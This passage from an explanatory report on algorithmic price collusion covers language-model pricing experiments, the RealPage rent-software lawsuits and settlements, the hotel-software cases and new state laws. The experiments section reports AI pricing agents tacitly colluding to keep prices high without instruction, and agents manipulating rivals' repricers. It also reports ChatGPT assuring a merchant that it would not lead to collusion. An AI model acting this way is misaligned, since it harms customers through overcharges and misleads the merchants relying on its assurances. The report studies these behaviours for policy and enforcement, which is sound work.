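Overall, mixing models had no reliable effect. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. In Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed combinations differed significantly from its single-model counterparts after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Institutional AI* (2026), two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model in that market.

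Lee's results seem to conflict with those of Keppo and colleagues because the two experiments varied the sellers in different ways. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by giving one seller a different goal, less information or another type of algorithm. Lee's sellers shared a goal and saw the same price history. Keppo and colleagues' larger and smaller models did too, and their prices stayed high. Neither experiment gives regulators much reason to expect competition between AI developers to keep prices down.

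Differences in reasoning and the number of rounds may explain another price gap. Four DeepSeek sellers reached $1.63 in Keppo and colleagues' market but $1.51 in Lee's. Keppo and colleagues used a model that reasons before it answers, and their market took 542 rounds to settle. Lee switched reasoning off and stopped after 200 rounds. A 300-round trial gave nearly the same results, but it was still well short of 542 rounds.

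### How the seller connects the model to the market

The same model can also price differently depending on the information it receives and how often it acts. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. In one set-up, which follows Fish and colleagues, the model receives both sellers' full price history and sets a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even in this market. In another, the model receives a summary of its own past profits every 25 rounds and assigns a probability to each possible price, and ordinary software then draws prices at random using those probabilities. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

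The second set-up is a realistic choice because it needs far fewer calls to an expensive model. It differs from the first in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show which feature lowers prices. The comparison does show that someone who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss the cause of a high price.

Bichler and colleagues also tested language models against older pricing programs. Programs that learn only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices when they played one another. Language-model agents adapted much faster and earned more than these programs while the programs were still learning, in the second set-up by undercutting them. Most of this advantage disappeared against programs that could calculate what they would have earned at every other price. Against simple undercutting rules, the agents found that they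 could raise the rival's price by setting a high price themselves, much as the "resetting" repricers on Amazon do. A seller therefore has its own reason to buy such an agent, whether or not its rivals have one.

Sellers may also let software write the prompt. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two agents the same strategic advice and had another language model rewrite it after each series of simulated markets. After three rounds of rewriting, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was significantly closer to its monopoly level. Total profit did not change significantly, because prices had been high from the start and the rewriting mainly divided the gains more evenly. The improved advice, which included keeping price differences stable and avoiding ties, also worked in markets that the agents had not seen.

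Tian barred the rewriting model from using the advice as a secret channel between the sellers. But the model read both sellers' records, and both sellers received the same text. The setup is therefore closer to two sellers sharing an adviser than to two sellers each improving their own prompt. A seller working alone could still end up with something like the profit prompt by trying several wordings and keeping the one that earned the most.

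### Attempts to prevent high prices

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, and the average price for two patient sellers fell from $2.31 to $1.04. That is far below the competitive price and leaves each seller with about a tenth of its competitive profit, so no firm would keep the instruction for long. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add it and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

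Warnings worked less well in two other studies. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI*, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but an outside enforcement mechanism did. The models, markets and wordings all differ, so a warning that works in one system may fail in another.

Garra also tested two remedies that do not depend on the agents following an instruction. The first, based on Harrington's work on cartel fines, subtracts expected damages that grow with the overcharge from a seller's profit. This brought prices with the profit prompt close to the competitive level and left no significant difference between the two prompts. The second adds a third active seller, which Garra calls a random entrant. It had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level for the enlarged market. Garra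 calls the evidence preliminary. Both remedies would be harder to use in real markets, because a court would have to estimate the competitive price to calculate an overcharge, and nobody can order a new competitor to enter.

A merchant cannot rule out collusive pricing by asking the model about it. In October 2024 Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. Several merchants could each get that answer, act in good faith and still end up with high prices.

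### From simulated markets to real shops

Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, according to Fish and colleagues. Keppo and colleagues write that such systems are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Assad and colleagues compared prices at German petrol stations before and after the stations adopted older pricing software, but none of these experiments with language models made such a comparison in a real market. The experiments show that high prices can arise without anyone asking for them, but not how often this happens or how much it costs customers.

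The simulated sellers also have more freedom than many real ones. Each sells one product to customers whose behaviour changes little or not at all, and no manager reviews its prices. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which the agent proposes a price change and a person approves it. A manager would probably not have left prices at $3.00 in Lee's all-Gemini markets, where sales were more than 90% below the competitive level. That manager might have accepted $1.91, which was profitable and stable.

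A test of one of these systems may also go out of date quickly. Lee collected the data on two consecutive days through the developers' online services, and could not rule out that a developer had changed a model in between. In markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average profit gain was 5% on the first day and 65% on the second. With ten runs a day and eleven combinations, one gap of this size could be due to chance. But if a shop rents its model over the internet, the program that sets its prices can change without the shop changing anything.

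## RealPage and rents set through shared software

In the experiments with language models, each seller had its own pricing agent. Many large American landlords instead set rents with software run by a single company, RealPage in Texas. Tenants, the Justice Department and several states have accused RealPage and its clients of using the software to keep rents above the competitive level. RealPage and the landlords deny this. Most of the cases that have ended were settled, so the evidence has not been tested at trial.

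### When competitors share a program

Competitors who hand their pricing to the same program no longer set prices independently through separate programs. In the earlier market, where two independent sellers charge $40 and a single owner would charge $80, a program that maximises the sellers' combined profit charges $80 from the first day. It doesn't have to learn that price by trial and error, and there is no rival program to punish for undercutting.

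Sharing a program need not raise prices, though. A program that finds the most profitable price for each client separately, taking the other client's price as given, charges $40. Many cases lie in between. Suppose that when the program sets a price for one client, it counts every dollar of the other's profit as w dollars, with w between 0 and 1. The price is then

p = 80 / (2 − w)

The price is $40 when w is 0, $53.33 when w is 0.5, and $80 when w is 1. Real software need not contain a number like w, because a rule that discourages clients from undercutting one another can raise prices in much the same way.

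The clients also have to follow the program's advice. Each earns $19,200 when both charge $80, but a client that ignored the recommendation and charged $53.33 would earn $25,600 until the other responded. High prices therefore last only if something stops clients from overriding the program, such as an agreement or the fear of a price war. Lawyers use the term "hub-and-spoke conspiracy" for an agreement among competitors (the rim) that runs through a common supplier (the hub). American courts disagree about what it takes to prove one.

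### From lease data to a recommended rent

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which accompanied its later settlement with RealPage, sets out the allegations and explains how the software works.

RealPage licenses three products. Two of them, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), take data directly from the software landlords use to manage leases and rent payments. The data include rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and forecasts of occupancy. Much of this is nonpublic competitor data, meaning details of rivals' actual prices, leases or occupancy that are not visible in advertised rents, such as the discount a flat's last tenant received or how many leases in a building end next month. The third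 product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), uses data that landlords enter by hand, which have sometimes included rivals' confidential figures.

AIRM contains three predictive models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a given building. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one after. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the building. It then recommends a rent for each floor plan and calculates a price for each flat.

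Rivals' data could enter this process during training and at runtime. In training, RealPage used past leases to teach the models general patterns, such as how many tenants leave after a 5% rent increase. At runtime, when the software calculates today's rents for a particular building, it could also use what competing buildings were charging and how full they were. This second use was more direct, because a rival's new lease could affect a recommendation within days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme* (2024), a RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data could help it find cases where it "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day", a difference of $480 over a year of monthly rent.

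A landlord could switch on automatic acceptance, which put recommended rents into effect without a manager's approval. RealPage also employed pricing advisers to consult with landlords on the software, and held user meetings where, the department alleged, competing landlords discussed pricing strategies. In the $80 example, a client gains by overriding the program, but the department argues that these practices discouraged landlords from doing so.

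### Features said to limit rent cuts

AIRM and YieldStar also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the models' ordinary result. The department alleged that these rules tended to push rents higher than competition would. The clearest example is a pair of limits the software took from competitors' data, which the complaint called a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling". The software did not recommend rents below the floor, but it could recommend rents above the ceiling.

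Suppose the floor is $1,500 and the ceiling is $2,000. In a weak month the models calculate a rent of $1,400, and the software recommends $1,500. In a strong month they calculate $2,100, and the software recommends $2,100. The recommendations average $1,800 over the two months, compared with $1,750 for the rents the models calculated.

The floor matters more when more neighbouring buildings use the same software. In a simplified version, the floor is the lowest rent among nearby buildings. If the manager of one building sets rents without the software and cuts them to $1,400, the floor drops too, and the other buildings can follow. But if every building uses the software, none can cut rents first, so rents stay at $1,500 however weak demand becomes, unless a manager overrides the recommendation.

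Another feature set a target for how many flats to lease on each floor plan. Suppose a building has 20 flats to fill, can fill them all at $1,800, and loses one tenant for every extra $25. Lowering the target to 18 raises the recommended rent to $1,850 and leaves two flats empty. A landlord that does this alone collects $33,300 a month instead of $36,000. This makes more sense if neighbouring buildings do the same, since tenants who refuse the higher rent then have fewer alternatives. The renters suing RealPage and the landlords allege that the defendants held back supply, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms representing the renters.

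The allegations about LRO are weaker. The Justice Department described LRO as a less restrictive alternative because it did not need the same confidential data from competitors. But the attorney general of the District of Columbia, who had sued separately, alleged that RealPage had programmed LRO to be anticompetitive as well. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the two also disagreed about whether RealPage was phasing LRO out.

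### What RealPage and the landlords say

RealPage called the allegations baseless when the Justice Department sued, according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reported that the company also said its products worked basically as they had when the department reviewed them some years earlier. This defense is somewhat persuasive, but the same features can have a larger effect once more landlords use them. According to the lawsuit, RealPage had about 80% of the market for this kind of software.

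RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argued that the company's use of confidential data had lowered rents. He said in The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025) that the data were aggregated and anonymised, and that they included rents that are typically lower than advertised rents. This is plausible. A landlord who advertises a flat at $2,000 a month but gives the first month free receives an average of $1,833 a month over a one-year lease. A program that uses only advertisements would compare its client's rent with $2,000, while one that uses lease data would compare it with $1,833.

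However, a landlord can learn from the same data that a rival is nearly full and has no reason to offer discounts, which makes it safer to raise rents. The net effect may well differ between cities and between good and bad years, so measuring it requires data on actual rents.

Landlords are also free to reject the recommendations, which they could not do under a contract that fixed rents. But the recommendations could still raise rents if most landlords accept them. Data on how often landlords accepted them, and whether they rejected as many increases as cuts, would be better evidence of the software's effect on rents than the right to refuse.

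The landlords deny wrongdoing too. Greystar, the largest landlord in the United States, said it settled with the Justice Department "to make clear the government's interpretation of the law", according to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation of RealPage preceded the lawsuits. In the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), LivCor, another large landlord, "specifically denies" any violation of the law.

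### Estimates of the effect on rents

Prosecutors said one landlord had raised its rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. This doesn't show how much of the increase the software caused, because rents nearby may have risen too. To estimate the software's effect, researchers have to compare landlords who used it with similar ones who didn't, or model what rents would have been without it.

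In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected data by hand on which property managers had adopted pricing software and matched it with buildings' rents and occupancy. Adopters raised rents more than other landlords when demand was strong and lowered them more when it was weak. That pattern supports RealPage's claim that the software helps landlords respond to the market.

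Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination by comparing two models of how adopters set rents. In the first, each adopter maximises its own profit. In the second, adopters also take one another's profits into account, much like the program with the weight w. The second model fitted the data better, and the estimated effect of coordination was about $25 a month per flat.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in December 2024. It put the cost at an average of $70 a month for flats whose landlords used pricing software, and at $3.8 billion nationwide in 2023, which implies about 4.5 million flats. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) notes that the council regarded its total as conservative. One reason the total may be too low is that landlords who don't use the software can also charge more when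 their competitors do.

Both estimates depend on a model of how readily tenants move to another building. If the model overstates their willingness to move, it underestimates the competitive rent and makes ordinary rents look coordinated. As with the German petrol stations, landlords who adopted the software may also differ from other landlords in ways not captured in the data. The council's estimate calculates what coordination would cost tenants, so it is not separate evidence that landlords coordinated. The $70 estimate is almost three times the $25 estimate, and higher rents in 2023 can explain only part of the gap.

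A third set of numbers comes from the renters' case, where the plan for dividing the settlement money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. On a rent of $1,500, that is $30 to $195 a month. The landlords did not concede these percentages.

All three sets of figures point to higher rents, but the increases range from under 2% of a typical rent to more than 10%. Calder-Wang and Kim's study is the most informative because it tested coordination against an alternative and also found a benefit from the software.

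### The federal settlement

The Justice Department announced its settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement mostly changes what the software may do.

| Practice | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
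| Using rivals' confidential data to calculate today's rent | The software may use only the property owner's own data and public data, with two exceptions |
| Training models on rivals' leases | The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in effect |
| Hard floor and soft ceiling | Rents may go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling, and the landlord sets the limit |
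| Lowering the target number of leases | RealPage may not reduce it artificially |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord chooses its own settings |
| Pressure to follow recommendations | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance |
| User meetings | RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on confidential data |

Both exceptions concern data from other landlords. The first covers buildings with less than two years of history whose owner has no comparable building elsewhere. RealPage may fill the gap with data from another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area. For example, it could use data from a Denver building to price a new one in Nashville. It could not then use the same data for a competing owner's building in Nashville, since that might make both buildings' rents move together. The second exception allows limited use of market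 surveys from before 30 September 2024.

The training rules allow RealPage to keep training models on confidential data, but restrict what the models can learn about a local market. Its three current models are not allowed to identify geographic effects narrower than a state, and future models trained on confidential data must not distinguish places within the country at all. RealPage may train only one model on rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

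The department chooses a monitor, paid by RealPage, to check compliance for three years, and can extend that term by up to 18 months. The department may also inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

### A green light or business as usual

Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, called the settlement a sham. According to Common Dreams, his main objection is that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The lawyer Basel Musharbash called the settlement "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

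The simulated markets support part of Hepner's objection. Calvano and colleagues' programs were given only past prices, which any competitor could have seen, and still set prices well above the competitive level. But the settlement also makes the hard floor symmetrical, which should help if the floor kept rents up, even where every landlord in a city uses RealPage. The settlement still allows them all to use RealPage, so most of the large landlords in a market can still get recommendations from one company's models.

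The law firm Taft reached a similar conclusion from the landlords' side in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, writing that landlords could carry on "mostly with business as usual". RealPage said that the deal formalised changes it had already made or planned. Both statements suggest that a sudden fall in rents is unlikely. The terms still have value, because a company can reverse a voluntary change but not one that a court enforces.

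Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that the department told the court the settlement fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement. If confidential data lowered rents, as RealPage argues, removing it should raise them, most of all in cities where many landlords used the software. If the data helped landlords coordinate, as the government alleges, rents in those cities should fall relative to other cities. The comparison will be difficult because the software changed gradually before the settlement, with no single date on which the old version stopped.

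### The landlords' settlements

The department has also settled with landlords one at a time, starting with Cortland in January 2025. It proposed settlements with Greystar in August 2025 and LivCor in December 2025. The court approved the Greystar settlement on 2 March 2026, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026).

Greystar and LivCor settled separately with nine states, for $7 million each. Greystar's settlement bars it from agreeing with other landlords to use a particular pricing product and from exchanging confidential data with them to set rents, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Continue Actions Against "RealPage Landlords," Multistate Settles for $7 Million*. A judge approved LivCor's settlement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

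On 6 July 2026 the department proposed terms for Willow Bridge, one of the country's largest apartment managers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the terms cover software Willow Bridge writes itself as well as software it buys. Willow Bridge's own software may not use other companies' confidential data even for training, whereas RealPage may still train on such data once they are old enough. The software also may not combine data from buildings that Willow Bridge manages for different owners. Otherwise, a manager who sets rents for several competing owners could coordinate those rents without any outside supplier. On 4 September the department proposed a settlement with another manager, Pinnacle.

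RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department did not end the states' lawsuit. The company argued that the settlement left the states nothing to sue over, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. His office confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case was still active when the federal settlement took effect (*RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

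### The renters' lawsuit

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and a federal court in Tennessee took over the combined cases. In the last week of December 2023, the judge refused to dismiss the claims of renters in ordinary apartment blocks, though the defendants had more success against student tenants, according to Law360's *IN RE: Realpage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation*. As in Amazon's case, the refusal meant only that the claims could go forward.

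On 15 October 2026 the court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.9 million in total. The settlements came in two groups, worth $141.8 million and about $218 million. Greystar agreed to pay $50 million. The landlords also agreed to change their business practices, and all of them deny wrongdoing.

The court order leaves the renters' claims against RealPage in place, as the Swedish business site Realtid reported in *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* ("Landlords pay 3.3 billion after suspected algorithm cartel"). The order dismisses the lawsuit only "as to the Settling Defendants", and RealPage is not among them on the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Some news reports gave the impression that the case had ended, including the headline of Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing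 case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026), although the article itself quotes the order.

Anyone who rented directly from the owner or manager of a building licensed for RealPage's software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 can claim a share of the fund. After lawyers' fees, which take a third of the fund, and other legal expenses, about $221.7 million remains. If two million people claimed, each would get about $110 before administration costs. The whole fund is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters lost in 2023 alone. That gap is weak evidence of who was right, because settlements also reflect the cost and uncertainty of a trial, and RealPage has not contributed to this settlement.

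The deal has also limited what some states can recover. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington state and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords, but not damages for residents whose claims the private settlements cover (Koenig, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, 2026). The five appealed, and 25 other states backed them (Perlman, *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*, 2026).

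### How much of it was undesigned

If the complaint is right, the case at least partly meets the first two conditions for an emergent outcome but fails the third. One landlord in a city of independent competitors could reasonably want a program that is slow to cut rents. The floor does most of its damage when neighbouring landlords use it too, so the outcome depends on interaction. The case fails the third condition because much of that interaction took place inside RealPage's software, which the company could inspect and change.

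As evidence that higher rents were intended, the department quoted RealPage's description of its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". It alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their rents, and that they spoke of a rising tide that raises all ships. One landlord wrote of the use of other subscribers' data, "That's classic price fixing". The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations colluded without being told to, but RealPage's designers built a floor into their software.

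Some landlords may have bought the software for its forecasts and paid no attention to how it used their rivals' data. Nobody had to choose the rent of a particular flat or the level of rents in Charlotte. If the complaint is right, people designed the upward pressure on rents, but the software and the market produced the particular rents.

The case would be closer to an emergent outcome if RealPage had maximised each client's profit separately and the shared data had still pushed up rents. Experts in the continuing lawsuits could test this by rerunning old recommendations without competitors' data and with a symmetrical floor. That would show how much the data and the original floor raised the recommendations. To estimate the effect on rents, they would also have to work out how landlords and tenants would have responded to lower recommendations.

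## When the law finds an agreement

Sellers in the United States may charge high prices if each sets its own, but agreeing on those prices with competitors can be a crime. The RealPage cases therefore depend on whether landlords who followed the same software had agreed to do so. Judges have faced the same question about hotels that share a pricing program, and may soon face it about sellers whose separate programs have learned to keep prices high.

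### What counts as an agreement

The main federal law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read these words together as requiring some form of agreement, according to *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. A plaintiff has to show a "meeting of minds" or something close to it. Requiring an agreement is also practical, because if high prices alone broke the law, judges would have to decide what each seller should have charged.

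Without an agreement, price increases that coincide are parallel conduct, which is lawful even if each seller knows exactly what the others are doing.

Conspirators rarely leave a record, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Courts call this evidence a "plus factor" because a plaintiff needs it in addition to parallel conduct. The Third Circuit lists a motive to conspire, behaviour that would make no sense for a firm facing competition, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors giving one another assurances. The first two prove less in a market with few sellers, where tacit collusion can explain both.

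To be illegal, an agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. Under the per se rule, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whatever its effect, so a fair price is no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. The choice of rule matters a great deal in software cases, because proof of harm may depend on estimates as contested as those of RealPage's effect on rents.

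### An agreement carried out in code

David Topkins was a director at a company that sold posters on Amazon. According to the charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), he and people at competing firms discussed the prices of certain posters and agreed to fix them, starting in September 2013. They then agreed to use particular pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes. Topkins wrote code that instructed his company's repricing software to set prices according to the agreement, and the firms exchanged price and sales figures to check that the agreement was working.

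Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. In *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the U.S. Department of Justice called the case its first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy specifically targeting e-commerce.

This case is legally easy because the sellers had agreed on prices before anyone wrote the code. The code still helped the cartel, because programs that coordinate price changes leave members less opportunity to gain by secretly undercutting the others.

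### The same hotel software in two courts

The software company Cendyn sells programs that recommend room rates to hotels. In separate cases, guests sued Cendyn and several casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Bea. Eleven months later, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case.

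| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn restrained trade | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Rivals' confidential data | Guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another | Guests alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' current rates and occupancy |
| Alleged acceptance of recommendations | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
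| Alleged limits on overrides | Staff needed permission in the software | Staff needed permission, were to override only in "need and extreme circumstances", and received scores for how often they did |
| Period over which hotels adopted the software | About 10 years | About 14 years |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The acceptance rate was the same in both complaints, so it can't explain the different results. The restrictions on overrides were stronger in the Atlantic City complaint, but pooled data and the type of claim mattered more. The Las Vegas guests originally alleged an agreement among the hotels, a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, but they abandoned that claim on appeal, so Bea had to assume that no such agreement existed.

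The two courts agree on much of the law. Both accept that hotels would break Section 1 if they agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, even if each could still reject them. Neither treats using the same software as a violation by itself. Bea wrote that his analysis "might change" if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared the hotels' confidential information, which is close to what the Atlantic City guests alleged.

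In *Gibson*, the guests also argued that each licence was itself an agreement, and that the court should examine the licences under the rule of reason because room rates had risen after the hotels signed. Bea held that a contract to pay for software and receive it does not limit how hotels compete for guests. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their customers like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a later check-out, but they would still want to win customers from one another.

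The comparison works well for a program that only studies customers, but less well for one that recommends prices to competing hotels, since such a program can discourage undercutting. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which supported the guests, argued that the court should have asked whether the licences harmed competition, and that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny. Bea worried that the guests' approach would make a hotel defend its room rates in court merely because it had hired a painter. The guests' lawyers took the question to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore remains in force, though the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

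The courts also drew different inferences from high room rates. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests also spend money in the casino. Suppose a hotel sells 800 rooms a night at $150 and could sell 850 at $140. Room revenue would fall from $120,000 to $119,000, so an ordinary hotel would keep the higher rate. But if the guests in each room also bring in $100 at the casino, the 50 extra rooms add $5,000, which more than covers the $1,000 loss. The Atlantic City hotels allegedly raised their rates while occupancy fell, and the Third Circuit wrote that it could think of no explanation except collusion. The Las Vegas guests had described a similar shift from full rooms to higher rates, but Bea replied that a firm competes by trying to maximise its profit.

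What happened in Atlantic City could have other explanations. If rivals matched the $140 rate immediately, the hotel might attract no extra guests and lose $8,000 a night, so a manager who expected this would leave the rate alone. Inflation probably also explains some of the increase in room rates. The guests alleged that the hotels charged 25% more in 2022 than in 2019 while renting 5% fewer rooms, but American consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same period. These explanations do not make the ruling wrong, because the guests needed only a plausible claim at this stage, but they will matter more when the guests have to prove it.

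Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes the different results to the facts alleged, while Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see an arguable split that might interest the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter have the stronger case on pooled data, given Bea's reservation. But the rulings may still lead lower courts to different results when a complaint describes the software vaguely. The New Jersey trial judge read the same Atlantic City complaint as the Third Circuit and found no allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

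Neither ruling establishes what Cendyn's software did, because both courts took the guests' allegations as true. The Third Circuit stated that it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works. It also refused to require the guests to give details of a proprietary program before they had a chance to obtain the evidence. Santoni (2026) reported in October that the court had declined the hotels' request to reconsider.

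### Yardi's rent software

Tenants have also sued Yardi, which competes with RealPage in rent-setting software. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, a federal court in Washington state let them pursue a per se claim in 2024. A year earlier, the Tennessee judge in the RealPage renters' case had allowed similar claims to proceed under the rule of reason. The Yardi tenants therefore have less to prove if they can show that the landlords agreed.

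In *Mach v. Yardi*, a California state court ruled for Yardi without a trial in 2025, after finding that the evidence did not show the program using one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rents. This ruling is compatible with the one in Washington because the judge there had not yet considered any evidence. A similar finding about Cendyn would badly weaken the Atlantic City guests' case.

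### A message to Lithuanian travel agents

European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so competitors can break it by coordinating without an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies shared. The system's administrator told the agencies in a message about a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

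The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it publicly distanced itself or reported the plan to the authorities. An agency could also rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. But proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough to show that an agency had read it.

Under this test, silence can count against a client that knows what a shared program will do to everyone's prices. That could make cases like the one in Atlantic City easier to prove in Europe. But European law still allows each firm to adapt to its rivals' behaviour, so it would probably not prohibit two separate programs that only track each other's public prices.

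### Four state laws

American states have begun to write rules specifically for pricing software. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith point out in *AB 325 and SB 763* that most of these rules concern housing, while California's applies to every industry.

| State | In force from | What the law bans | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | December 2025 | Setting rents with a service that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them | Probably not covered |
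| California | January 2026 | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or together with coercion | Not covered |
| Connecticut | January 2026 | Setting rents or occupancy with software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data | Not covered if they use only public data |
| New Jersey | July 2027 | Using services that coordinate rents, and "parallel pricing coordination" | Possibly covered |

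California defines a common pricing algorithm as one "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*. A repricer that two Amazon sellers rent from the same company could fit this definition, even if it uses only publicly listed prices. But using it would be illegal only as part of a conspiracy or if someone coerced another person into adopting its prices. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's plan to target algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement confirming that the law doesn't affect a firm's own proprietary tools.

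Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the law may not make much new conduct illegal, because conspiracies were already illegal. The ban on coercion could go further because, as worded in the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 16729* (2025), it doesn't require a plaintiff to show that competitors agreed. A supplier that forced its clients to accept its recommendations might therefore be liable even if those clients had never heard of one another.

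California also made it easier to bring a case. Plaintiffs in federal court generally have to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action, according to Morgan Lewis. In California, they now only have to allege a plausible conspiracy. This standard applies to all agreements covered by the state's antitrust law, whether or not they involve software. A separate act raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

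The housing laws are narrower but require less proof. Connecticut's ban depends on what the software does with data, so a landlord can break it without agreeing to anything. New York's law covers services that use public as well as confidential rents, which would address part of Hepner's complaint about the RealPage settlement.

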